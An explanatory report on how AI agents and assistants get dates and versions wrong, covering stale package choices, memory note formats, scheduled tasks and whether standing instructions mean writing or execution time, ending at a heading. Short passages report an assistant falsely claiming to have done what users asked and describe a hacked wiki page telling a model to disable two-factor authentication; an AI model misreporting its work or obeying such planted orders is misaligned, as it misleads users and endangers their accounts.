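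Coding agents can look versions up, and often do. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave each agent 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (a language or service with its own packages). Each task described a feature without mentioning a package, and each agent tried it three times. The researchers called a version stale if it ruled out the newest stable release as of 2 October 2026. The totals leave out runs in which the agent didn't use the expected package.

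| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs on GitHub) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The ecosystems differ mainly in how easily an agent can avoid relying on memory. For npm, PyPI, Go and Cargo, an agent can run a command that finds and records the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents typed version labels from memory. They wrote "v4" for one common component that had reached v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

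Agents' work on real projects shows a similar but weaker tendency. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added, compared with about 9% in earlier research on chat models. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.5% of the time and humans 1.6%. Fixing these vulnerable choices required a new major version in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the humans'. This may be because the agents picked from old branches more often, but the two groups may also have worked on different kinds of change.

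These figures show which versions models choose when nobody has asked for the latest one. The line in the developer's instruction file would probably lower the rates. Sharma and colleagues say that asking for the latest version sometimes works, but they did not measure how often.

### Three failures and their remedies

An agent that writes 3.1.0 on 20 November 2026 may have made any of three mistakes, and a fix for one may not correct the others.

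| What goes wrong | How it leads to 3.1.0 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the date | It takes the present to be around January 2026 and has no reason to doubt its memory | Supply the current date |
| The model knows the date but not what has come out since | It can tell that ten months have passed but cannot name 3.2.0 or 3.3.0 | Give it a search tool or access to the package registry |
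| The model has reason to think it is out of date and answers from memory anyway | It writes 3.1.0, perhaps adding that a newer release may exist | Instruct it to check before answering |

Supplying the date is the easiest remedy, and some software does it automatically. According to *The Date You Didn't Set*, the code that formats conversations for Llama-3.2-3B inserts the current date directly below the line that gives the model's cutoff, so the model can compare the two. The equivalent code for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model adds the date only if the developer hasn't written a system prompt. A developer who writes one may therefore remove the date without realising it.

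Even a model that knows the date has to look up the package to learn that 3.3.0 exists. In the Maven tasks, Opus looked things up more often than DeepSeek and made fewer mistakes. Opus consulted the registry before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly for one package.

Looking up the latest version can also fail. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index and got old releases labelled as the newest. In another run, it found that a database connector had reached version 26.7.0 under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

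The cutoff can also affect how a model judges what it finds. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that rejects a stale version and tells the agent which version to use instead. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that these messages were a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate a model. One reason it gave was that "v7 doesn't exist". Its suspicion was partly justified, because the software running it passed on the message without saying where it came from. Opus, whose software instructed it to treat such messages as coming from the user, never raised the suspicion. A search result is more likely to persuade a model if the model can verify its source.

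Models with a search tool can be good at recognising when to use it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of questions about news from after their training, and on only 2 of 200 questions about general knowledge. The researchers caution that the wording of the questions may have prompted some of the searches. A version number in a project file gives fewer such clues that a search is needed, which may be why neither agent in the *YUL* experiment looked up its GitHub Actions labels.

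An instruction to check is meant for a model that has reason to doubt its answer but gives it anyway. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied programming chats from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that had no web access, and found 450 in which a user assumed an ability the assistant lacked, such as reading a web page. The assistant plainly refused in only a minority of them. In others it answered with a qualification or falsely claimed to have done what the user asked. The models are old and the requests went well beyond software versions, but an assistant that mentions its cutoff and then names a "latest" release from memory does much the same.

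*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) prints an example of the remedy, a web tool's instructions that tell the model to browse whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is up to date. They mention an outdated software library as a case where a small mistake can have serious consequences, and they name kinds of information that change often, such as prices and sports results. Naming these helps because, according to *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), models struggle to decide when to look something up if nothing signals that a question needs fresh information.

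Such an instruction does little if the model has no way to look up versions. Wang and colleagues told ten models, which had no tools, to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The share of programs with at least one vulnerable version fell by at most 2.2 percentage points for any model, and it rose for four. When the researchers instead put suitable version numbers in the prompt, the share fell from 37–56% to 11–28%.

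If a mistake would be serious, a program can check the version and enforce the correction instead of leaving it to the model. The *YUL* tool blocks the agent from saving a stale version, so the agent has to correct it first. With the tool in place, 39 of Opus's 42 stale runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54 ended on the newest release.

### The same line with and without search

Suppose the developer's agent has the date in its prompt but can neither search nor run commands. It is told to "use the newest stable release", and the newest one in its training data, which ends ten months ago, is 3.1.0. Writing exactly 3.1.0 would treat the cutoff as the present. The agent could instead write "3.1.0 or any later stable release" and tell the developer that it couldn't check for a newer one. The installation tool will then select 3.3.0 when somebody runs it, unless a lockfile holds the project to an older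 release. An agent without search can therefore give "newest" a floating reference by leaving the lookup to the installation tool.

An agent with search has more steps to take:

1. It asks the registry for the package's releases, preferably without going through a search site that may have an old index.
2. It discards test releases, because the line says "stable".
3. It finds 3.3.0, released two days earlier.
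4. It checks whether the rest of the website works with 3.3.0.
5. It records the version it chose and the date of the lookup, so that a later reader won't mistake the choice for a permanent one.

Step 4 is easy to leave out because the instruction doesn't mention it. But the developer presumably wants a working website as well as a new package.

### When the older release is right

Suppose the website takes payments through a plug-in that works only with the 2.9 branch of the order-form package. Installing 3.3.0 would then break the checkout. The best choice is 2.9.2, the newest release that the plug-in supports. A scorer that rewards only the newest release would get this backwards:

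| Agent's choice | How it chose | Scorer's verdict | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3.0 | looked up the newest release and stopped there | correct | the checkout breaks |
| 2.9.2 | looked up the releases and read the plug-in's requirements | stale | the checkout works, with the latest repair |
| 2.9.1 | remembered it | stale | the checkout works, without the latest repair |
| 3.1.0 | remembered it | stale | the checkout breaks |

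The scorer gives the most careful agent the same mark as the two that relied on memory and full marks to an agent that broke the website.

In the *YUL* experiment, both agents chose an old version of a set of Go tools because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. In a Maven task involving a Java 7 project, both agents chose old releases of the programming language Kotlin in most runs to stay compatible with the project. DeepSeek found its release by building the project with one older release after another. Sharma and colleagues describe these choices as deliberate but still count them as stale.

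The effect on their totals is modest. Even if Opus's three stale Go runs and three Kotlin runs were deliberate, it would still have written an outdated version in 36 of 146 runs, or 25%. The tool's enforcement of the same rule is a more serious problem. It corrected all 22 of DeepSeek's stale Maven runs, and the researchers count each correction as a success. If any of those runs had chosen an old Kotlin release to support Java 7, the tool pushed the agent to give up a project requirement.

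Wang and colleagues found that the newest package releases can work badly in an older project. In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 usually listed packages without versions, and the researchers filled in the newest releases as of February 2026. With Python 3.12, 92% of its programs installed and passed a check for coding errors, but only 15% did with the older Python 3.10. When GPT-5.4 gave versions from memory, the figures were 79% and 75%. A normal installation tool would have avoided some of the Python 3.10 failures by choosing older releases.

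An agent can also find the right package and still write code for the wrong version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests models on writing code that works with a stated library version, and leading models succeeded only about half the time. In one example, the correct function depends on whether the installed version includes it, and a coding assistant failed even though it could search the web. Documentation for the latest version can mislead an agent working on an older one.

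The same caution applies to the names of AI models in generated code. Published counts of outdated model names are harder to find than counts of outdated packages. An old name also isn't always a mistake. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) advises developers to name a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, because the provider can change which model "gpt-4o" refers to. A team that has tested its product with that version may have good reason to keep it, and an agent that updates the name could change how the product behaves.

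A fairer scorer would first identify the releases compatible with the rest of the project and then reward the newest of those. It would also record whether the agent looked the version up, because an agent that supplies 2.9.1 from memory keeps the shop's checkout working only by luck.

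## How deployed assistants store and re-read time words

An assistant's designers have to decide what it saves when a user says "last Friday". Some publish their decision in product documentation or in prompts printed in research papers. These texts show what the designers chose, but they aren't evidence that the choice works best, because a designer can write "never convert dates" into a prompt without testing the alternative.

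### "Last Friday" in two memory designs

In an assistant with saved memory, a language model typically reads each conversation and writes short notes about it. Later conversations load only the notes that look relevant, so a time word can become separated from the date the user said it.

*DyadMem*, a test of long-term memory from October 2026, includes the prompt its researchers used for writing such notes. The model must convert a relative date to an absolute one whenever the session date and message time make that possible. It can write the absolute date alone or put it in brackets after the original words. Vague expressions such as "recently" can stay, but the model must not add "currently" to a note unless the user indicated it.

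*TiMem* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a note after every exchange, then merges the notes into summaries of the session, the day and the week, and finally into a profile that it updates monthly. The prompts for the first three levels instruct the model to keep time words such as "last Friday" exactly as the speaker said them. Each note also has a start and an end time, and a model converts the time words to dates only when somebody asks a question. In the answering prompt's example, a memory from 4 May 2022 mentions a trip to India "last year", so the trip was in 2021.

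Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine shop tells her assistant on Tuesday 9 June 2026, "We ended the free-filter offer last Friday." She means 5 June. *DyadMem* has no weekly or monthly summaries, so its later rows below show what would happen if somebody summarised its notes and kept the date.

| Text | With *DyadMem*'s rule | With *TiMem*'s rule |
|---|---|---|
| note of 9 June | "ended the offer last Friday (2026-06-05)" | "ended the offer last Friday", dated 9 June |
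| summary of 8 to 14 June | "ended the offer on 2026-06-05" | perhaps "last Friday", dated 8 to 14 June |
| profile for June | "ended the offer on 2026-06-05" | perhaps "last Friday", dated 1 to 30 June |

Both notes of 9 June are clear. The second summary may not be, because TiMem's weekly and monthly prompts have no rule about relative dates and the model may copy the phrase unchanged. Counting back from the first day of the week gives 5 June, but from the last day it gives 12 June. In the monthly profile, counting back from the first or last day of the month gives 29 May or 26 June, and both are wrong.

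TiMem has a safeguard because it keeps the original notes and starts each search with them. For a simple question, it loads the profile and notes on single exchanges and sessions. The answering model would probably receive the 9 June note, but it might also receive a profile that seems to give another date.

Keeping the original words also lets a later reader correct a bad conversion. In an example from the answering prompt in *HERO* (2026), a note dated 15 March 2023 has someone saying she went to the vet "yesterday", and the prompt gives 15 March as the correct date of the visit, when it should be 14 March. If a system saved that answer and discarded "yesterday", nobody could find the mistake from the note. *DyadMem*'s bracketed form avoids this, provided later summaries keep both parts.

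Neither paper measures the effect of its rule. *DyadMem* compares 20 models but keeps the prompts the same throughout. Li and colleagues report that TiMem answered 77.6% of 321 time-related questions correctly, against 69.5% for the next best system, but the two systems differ in much more than their treatment of dates. Removing the notes on single exchanges lowered TiMem's overall score on the same test from 75.3% to 57.1%, but this took away details of every kind, so the drop is weak evidence about dates. The closest evidence is still Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which adding dates after words like "yesterday" helped a lot on one test and little on another.

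*DyadMem* shows that a conversion rule often has nothing to convert. On average, the 16 open-weight models wrote down only 15% of the information that annotators thought worth saving, and the four proprietary models wrote down 18%.

### Other places to do the conversion

Several other designs convert relative time words to dates when the model writes the note. The prompt in *CreaMem* (2026) does this using the conversation's timestamp. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) converts them only when the software supplies a session date, which may be missing, according to its prompt. In *ENGRAM* (2025), the model leaves words such as "yesterday" out of the summary and puts the date of the event in a separate field. If a user says on 22 July 2024 that he went camping "last month", the field gets "June 2024", which is as precise as what he said.

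*T-Mem* (2026) leaves the conversion to the answering model, as TiMem does. The user's question can also contain a relative date, which needs a different reference date. If the user asks in November what she decided "last week", she means the week before she asked, whatever the dates on her notes. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) resolves time words in a question against the date of the question.

### Why conversion ruins standing orders

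Conversion suits the free-filter note because the note records an event, and the offer ended on 5 June no matter who reads the note later. But if the owner also says, "Summarise today's news each morning", converting "today" changes the order to "Summarise the news of 9 June 2026 each morning", and she will get the same news every day. PostgreSQL users make this mistake when they put `'now'` in quotation marks.

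*DyadMem*'s note-writing prompt has a separate category for standing orders, typically marked by "from now on", but its rule for converting relative dates applies to the text of every memory. A model that followed the rule literally would replace "today" in a standing order about "today's news" with the date the order was written. The paper doesn't report whether any model did this. A designer could prevent it by having the model first classify each sentence as a standing order or a record, then convert dates only in records.

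Even that would be too coarse for some orders, because one sentence can contain both kinds of word. All the orders below are from 9 June 2026.

| Order | Convert | Leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise today's news each morning" | nothing | "today's" |
| "From now on, summarise today's news each morning" | "now", which gives the start date | "today's" |
| "Tomorrow, send the latest figures" | "tomorrow" | "latest" |
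| "Tomorrow, send the figures as they stand today" | "tomorrow" and "today" | nothing |

In the last order, the assistant should send the figures on Wednesday 10 June as they stood on Tuesday 9 June. If the sales system shows only running totals, Tuesday's figures will be gone by Wednesday, so a note containing the order and both dates isn't enough. The assistant also has to copy the figures on Tuesday and send that copy the next day.

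### How products store scheduled prompts

Many assistants can save a prompt and run it later. OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025), a guide to this feature in ChatGPT, suggests a summary of the top three industry headlines every weekday at 9 a.m. A Google help page, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, suggests a daily 7 a.m. prompt asking what to prioritise "for the day". Both prompts need to be interpreted relative to the day they run, since users want that morning's headlines and priorities.

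Products can separate the schedule from the task. Anthropic's documentation for cloud tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, describes this for a single run. A user types a request such as "clean up feature flag in one week". Claude calculates the run time from the current time and shows the user an exact timestamp to confirm before saving. The service later sends the saved prompt to a new session. "In one week" is therefore resolved when the user writes the request, while time words in the task itself can be interpreted when it runs.

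The split leaves some time words ambiguous. Anthropic's documentation for its desktop app gives the example "next Monday at 9am, summarize the pull requests merged since Friday" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). If a developer types this on Wednesday 10 June 2026, "next Monday" is 15 June. "Friday" most naturally means 12 June, which hasn't happened yet when she types the request, but it could also mean 5 June, the previous Friday. If the run starts late, on Saturday 20 June, an assistant that uses the current date will take "Friday" to be 19 June and leave out a week of changes.

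An assistant may treat place words differently from time words. According to 9to5Google, scheduled actions in Google's Gemini app that depend on location use the place where the user created them. If a user schedules "Tell me today's weather here" in Bristol and then moves to Leeds, the action will still report the current day's weather, but for Bristol.

### Which clock, and what happens to a late run

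Claude Code can run saved prompts in the cloud, in the desktop app or within an open session. The session version has its own rules, which Anthropic describes in a third document.

| Where the prompt runs | Time zone of the schedule | Late or missed runs |
|---|---|---|
| cloud | the user's own for preset schedules; UTC for a plain cron expression | a run set for exactly on the hour can start several minutes late |
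| desktop app | the user's own | one catch-up run, for the most recent time missed in the last seven days |
| open session | the user's own | the prompt waits while Claude is busy; runs missed while the session was closed do not happen |

The difference between local time and UTC, the international reference time, can change the date. For example, the cron expression `0 3 * * 1`, a short code for a schedule, means 03:00 on Monday in UTC, which is 20:00 on Sunday in Los Angeles in summer. If the prompt asks for "today's orders" at a Los Angeles shop, the assistant will look for Monday's orders if it takes the date from the schedule's clock, or Sunday's if it uses the shop's.

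In the desktop app, scheduled tasks run only while the computer is awake. Suppose the owner schedules "Summarise today's orders" for 17:00 on weekdays, and her laptop sleeps from noon on Monday 8 June until 08:00 on Wednesday 10 June.

| Run was due | What the app does | "Today's orders", reckoned from the due time | "Today's orders", reckoned from the actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 17:00 | discards the run | no summary | no summary |
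| Tuesday, 17:00 | starts it on Wednesday at about 08:00 | Tuesday's | Wednesday's so far |
| Wednesday, 17:00 | runs it soon after 17:00 | Wednesday's | Wednesday's |

The owner most likely wants Tuesday's orders from the catch-up run, so it matters whether the assistant knows when the run was due. "Execution time" could mean either when the run was due or when it actually ran, but neither reading refers to Monday's orders. Snowflake, a data company, uses much the same rule in its coding agent. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* adds that the history labels the late run as a "catch-up" run, so the user can at least see what happened.

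Anthropic warns users that a 9 a.m. task might run at 11 p.m., and suggests adding a condition to the prompt, such as skipping the work after 5 p.m. and reporting what was missed. A 5 p.m. cutoff would not help the owner, whose catch-up run starts at 8 a.m. The documentation for cloud tasks describes a more useful pattern, where a task processes everything "since the last run". The Wednesday morning summary would then include Monday and Tuesday. But each run starts a new session, so the assistant needs a record of when it last did the work.

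A run can also start too early. In an open session, Claude Code starts some one-time tasks scheduled for the hour or half hour up to 90 seconds early, so that many users' tasks don't all arrive at once. If the owner schedules "Post today's offer" for midnight at the start of 1 July, the task could run at 23:58:30 on 30 June and post the offer that is about to end. Scheduling it for 00:03 avoids the problem.

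Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* that ChatGPT users can schedule a task for "morning", "afternoon" or "evening" without naming an hour. The looser timing matters if the task is to report a share price, but not if it is to put together a weekly reading list.

Two of Anthropic's rules limit the effect of old prompts. Repeating tasks in an open session expire after seven days, so that nobody leaves one running for months by accident. In the cloud service, a saved prompt doesn't count as the user's approval of an action during the run. If a user writes "I now approve all refunds" into a daily task, that doesn't count as approval of each new day's refunds.

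### Dates in system prompts

A developer can tell a model the date by putting a placeholder in the system prompt. One of the answering prompts that Li and colleagues print contains the line "Current Date: {current_date}". Software replaces the part in curly brackets with the date before the model sees the text.

The developer still has to decide when to fill the date slot. Suppose a customer opens a chat with a shop at 23:50 on 20 November 2026, and the software writes "Today is 20 November 2026" at the top. At 00:10 she asks for today's offer. The date in the prompt is now wrong, and nothing in the conversation shows this unless the messages have timestamps. The same thing can happen to a scheduled run that stops to ask for permission. If the user answers two days later, the session resumes with the date it had at the start.

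Updating the date line with every message keeps it current but removes the earlier date, which the model needs to interpret older messages. At 23:55 on Friday, the customer wrote, "I'll collect it tomorrow", meaning Saturday. If the only date the model can see is 21 November, it may take "tomorrow" to mean Sunday. It is better to leave the opening date unchanged, label it as the start of the session, and timestamp each new message. The model can then interpret each message relative to when the customer sent it.

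If a customer asks at 00:10 on Saturday, "When do you open tomorrow?", she probably means later that morning, because she hasn't been to bed. An assistant that gives only Sunday's hours would be correct by the calendar but wouldn't help her. It can avoid the problem by naming the day in its answer.

A developer who copies a system prompt from its template gets the slot for the current date. If she copies it from a conversation log instead, she gets the fixed text "Today is 20 November 2026", and every later conversation starts with that date. Anyone who tests the new assistant on 20 November will see nothing wrong, because the date is still correct.

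### How a prompt goes stale

By November 2026, the shop's system prompt might contain these three lines, all correct when somebody wrote them:

- "Every machine comes with a free filter this month."
- "Our latest machine is the Model 5."
- "Your knowledge ends in January 2026."

The first line referred to March 2025. Giving the assistant the right date makes this line riskier, because the assistant can now read "this month" as November and promise a filter that the shop stopped giving away long ago. If the line said "until 31 March 2025" instead, the assistant could tell from the date that the offer was over.

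The second line becomes false when the manufacturer releases the Model 6. The owner could have avoided this by leaving out the name and telling the assistant to check the catalogue.

The third line becomes wrong when the developer changes the language model and keeps the prompt. A newer model would then deny having information that it has, and perhaps search for it needlessly. Switching to an older model, perhaps to save money, is worse. If that model's knowledge ends in May 2025, the prompt overstates its cutoff by eight months, and the model may skip a search that it needs. The safest remedy is to fill in the cutoff from the same setting that selects the model.

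According to Anthropic, a scheduled task in Claude Code's desktop app can run on a default model chosen by the user's organisation. If an administrator changes that default, a statement about the model's training cutoff in someone else's saved prompt can become false, and the prompt's author may never find out.

Public reports of a stale system prompt misleading customers are hard to find, perhaps because outsiders seldom see the prompt or its history. Anthropic's documentation shows a milder case of outdated wording. The company has renamed "routines" to "scheduled tasks", but some users still see the old name. The documentation therefore includes instructions for users whose button is labeled "New routine" and explains how to check which layout they have. A saved instruction to "click New routine" would be right for one user and wrong for another on the same day, so knowing when it was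 written isn't enough to tell whether it still works.

Saved memories also go out of date. *DyadMem* tries to keep short-lived information out of long-term facts by testing whether it will still be true a week later. This excludes prices and the weather but allows opening hours. The paper's prompt for inventing conversations gives "the shop downstairs is closed on Mondays" as an example of a fact, which would pass the one-week test but may be wrong after twenty months.

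Having a model delete outdated notes is risky. *DyadMem* reports that when models were asked to update a set of notes after a new conversation, about 84% of the deletions that open-weight models proposed were wrong, as were 78% of those from proprietary models.

*CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps old notes and selects which ones to use for each question. If a user moves from Seattle to Boston, the system can still use the Seattle note for questions about the past, but not for questions about the present. Age alone doesn't make a note stale, which is sensible for a birthplace. But the system could treat a note about the shop's Monday closing as current for years if the owner never mentions that the hours have changed.

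### What a reader needs to recover the anchor

A reader who finds "We are now closed on Mondays" needs to know who wrote it, when they wrote it, and when somebody last checked it. A stored line could carry all three:

```
text:          We are now closed on Mondays.
author:        shop owner
written:       2025-03-03
last reviewed: 2026-09-14
```

The author's name identifies who "we" are and whom to ask. "Now" refers to the date of writing. The review date shows how long the report has been known to hold, but it doesn't change what "now" refers to. The closing was new in March 2025, but an assistant that confused that date with the September 2026 review date might announce it to customers as news eighteen months later.

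The formats in this section store only some of this information. The table lists the fields their designers describe, but a running system may store more elsewhere.

| Format | Date it keeps | Author or source |
|---|---|---|
| *DyadMem* | no separate field; converted dates are in the text | in the text |
| *TiMem* | start and end of the period the note covers | in the text |
| *CreaMem* | timestamp of the conversation | a field for the person who acted |
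| *ENGRAM* | date of the event | in the text |
| *LycheeMemory V2* | a date field, which depends on having a session date | the speaker's name in the text, if known |
| *CALM* | a time for each note | a field for the source |
| Claude Code desktop task file | none | none |

None of these lists includes a last review date. Seven formats are too few to estimate how common this omission is among deployed assistants. Five of them also come from systems built to answer questions about past conversations, where the date of an event matters more than the date an entry was last reviewed.

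A single date field can also be ambiguous. Suppose a user says on 22 July, "I'm going to the park tomorrow." ENGRAM's format stores 23 July, the date of the event. If the summary reads "a trip to the park", a later reader can't tell whether the user was planning the visit or remembering it, because the date of writing is missing. With both dates, the reader would see that the note was written before the trip and that nobody has recorded whether the trip took place. *DyadMem* guards against this by telling the model never to turn "plans to do" into "has done".

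The task file in Claude Code's desktop app contains a name, a description and the prompt. The computer records when the file last changed, but not which lines changed. A task can also rewrite its own prompt if the user approves, so a line that the user seems to have written may be the assistant's paraphrase of what she wanted months earlier.

Developers who keep their prompts in Git, a program for tracking changes to files, can see who last changed each line and when. They still have to record reviews themselves, since Git doesn't track when someone rereads a line without changing it. When they copy a line into another prompt, they should also copy the date it was first written.

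## Arguments for writing time, execution time or the author's purpose

Knowing who wrote an instruction and when may not settle which time its words refer to. Suppose the shop owner wrote "Pay the currently approved vendors" on 3 March 2025, and an assistant carries out the instruction on 20 November 2026. The assistant can compare the lists of approved vendors from those two days, but the date of the instruction doesn't show which list she meant. An AI system could always go by writing time, always go by execution time, or choose whichever time serves the author's purpose.

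### The case for and against each rule

The argument for writing time is based on consent. An owner who approved three vendors can't have agreed to pay a fourth she had never heard of. Under this rule, her approval covers only those three until she makes a new decision. Anyone who has the note and the old list can check what the assistant may do, and nobody else can change what she approved by editing the list.

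But she may record her new decision somewhere else. If she removes a vendor from the list in 2026 after a dispute over false invoices and forgets about the prompt, an assistant that goes by writing time would keep paying that vendor. People also approve procedures whose results they can't foresee. Someone who asks for a summary of "today's news each morning" has agreed to summaries of news that hasn't happened yet.

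Supporters of execution time can argue that people write standing instructions so that someone will apply them to new facts when the author isn't there. If the owner of an instruction that refers to a vendor list had wanted to freeze the list, she could have named the vendors or given a date. Execution time is also the easiest rule to follow, because the assistant can look up the present list even if it doesn't know when she wrote the instruction.

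But she could equally have written "whoever is on the list when you pay", so the missing date proves little. The argument also assumes that she foresaw a delay, and the owner who left Friday's note in the stockroom didn't. Using execution time also gives power to whoever controls the facts, so a bookkeeper who can edit the vendor list can decide whom the assistant pays.

The purpose rule is to choose the anchor that lets the instruction achieve its evident aim. Its supporters can argue that the other rules are convincing only when they also achieve that aim. For example, it seems right to freeze the list when that keeps out a fraudster, and to update when that brings in the morning's news. A sensible employee reads the shop's prompt this way and interprets every line correctly.

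However, the owner can't be sure in advance what she has authorised, because careful readers may disagree about her purpose. She may have wanted to pay suppliers on time, or to pay only firms she had checked, and these aims conflict when a vendor is new. Both sides in *Carcieri* could also point to a plausible purpose. A reader free to choose the purpose can choose the result, and may substitute its own judgement for the owner's without noticing.

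A partial remedy is to let purpose decide only between anchors that people already use for the word, much as Radulescu's list of conditions limits what an author can mean. The assistant could then choose the March list or the November list, but it couldn't pay a vendor missing from both because the owner seemed likely to approve the firm. This limits the damage from a bad guess, though the choice between the two lists is still hard to predict.

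### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Both companies ask their models to consider what people intend, and both try to limit how far models take this. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the version of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it asks models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation and to remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI treats this faithfulness as the foundation of the Model Spec.

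OpenAI also recognises the main objection to the purpose rule, warning in its model spec about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Part of the remedy is for the model to show its guess. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers for someone who earlier mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it.

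OpenAI worried about misread instructions before this update. An earlier version of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes the example of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting things. In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expected agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. The date of the vendor list is one such detail.

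*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally", and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) didn't foresee a situation, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want.

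In an example from Anthropic, a system prompt requires formal English and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten about other languages, or may have wanted English even for users who write in another language. If the rest of the prompt doesn't make clear which, Claude might reply formally in both English and French. An assistant can sometimes handle an ambiguous time word the same way, by doing something that satisfies both readings.

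Anthropic usually prefers judgement to strict rules, but admits that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful. An owner therefore has a reason to put a fixed limit on payments, even if she leaves product recommendations to the assistant's judgement.

Anthropic's guidance on interpreting requests sets no rule for "now", "current" or "latest", and it doesn't discuss instructions that have been in place for months. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a detailed press account of OpenAI's new Model Spec, mentions no rule for time words either, though a news article could easily omit one. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents show what the companies are aiming for but are poor evidence of how a model would actually interpret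 time words.

### "Pay the currently approved vendors"

Suppose the shop has invoices from three vendors on 20 November 2026:

| Vendor | List of 3 March 2025 | List of 20 November 2026 | By writing time | By execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | included | removed by the owner | pay | do not pay |
| Birch | included | included | pay | pay |
| Dune | absent | added by the bookkeeper | do not pay | pay |

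The purpose rule gives the same answer as the execution-time rule for Alder, because the owner has since decided to stop using that vendor. For Dune, its answer depends on how vendors are added to the list. If the bookkeeper adds only firms that the owner has checked, the assistant should pay, but if anyone in the office can add a name, the list is poor evidence that the owner approved Dune.

Neither date is more cautious for every vendor. Switching from the March list to the November list lets the assistant pay Dune and stops it from paying Alder. Both lists include Birch, so the assistant can pay Birch straight away while it holds the other two invoices.

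Whether the assistant should ask about Dune depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that the owner would approve the payment. Money paid in error is lost, a delay leads to a £10 late fee, and a question takes £5 worth of the owner's time.

expected cost of paying = 0.05 × the invoice

expected cost of holding the invoice = 0.95 × £10 = £9.50

cost of asking = £5

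The expected cost of paying is £150 for a £3,000 invoice, so the assistant should ask first, but only £1.50 for a £30 invoice, so it should pay without asking. Paying and asking have the same expected cost at £100. These figures are invented, and the assistant's estimate of 95% could be badly wrong. A fraudster who knew the threshold could also send fifty invoices for £90 each, so the assistant should apply the threshold to the total a new vendor has billed.

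An approved name isn't always enough to justify a payment. In one of the Model Spec's examples, as Clubic reports it, a model may pay a vendor's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the vendor's bank details change from one month to the next. If that happened with Birch, an assistant following either list would pay, and the money could go to a thief.

### "Follow the latest safety policy"

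An owner who writes "latest" presumably expects the safety policy to change. An assistant that went by writing time would still follow the policy of March 2025, even if the shop had since found a dangerous gap in it. Execution time normally serves the owner's purpose better, because owners revise a safety policy so that people will follow the new version.

Following a revised policy is risky because the revision may give the assistant more power. Suppose the March policy requires a person to approve refunds above £200, and a new version raises the limit to £2,000. By execution time, the assistant can make much larger refunds without approval, though the owner may never have agreed to this. If the new version instead lowers the limit to £50, staff have to approve more refunds, which is less harmful even if somebody changed the number by mistake.

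Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions that make it more conservative. Its example is a message that is presented as the operator's but may be from the user. The same reasoning suggests that the shop's assistant should adopt the £50 limit at once and check with the owner before relying on the £2,000 one.

The Model Spec includes a case in which the latest policy may be an attack. According to Clubic, a company asks the model to apply new security rules from its internal wiki, and the model finds among them an order to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should pause and ask for confirmation, since somebody may have hacked the page. The request to follow the wiki is genuine and the page is the newest version, so if the page was hacked, reading "latest" as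 of execution time would lead the model to carry out the attacker's order.

A stricter policy can do harm too. Suppose a new version forbids the assistant to discuss faults, and a customer writes that smoke is coming from her coffee machine. Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. The assistant should therefore consider what a new restriction would prevent it from doing before assuming the restriction is harmless.

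### "Do not contact Dana now"

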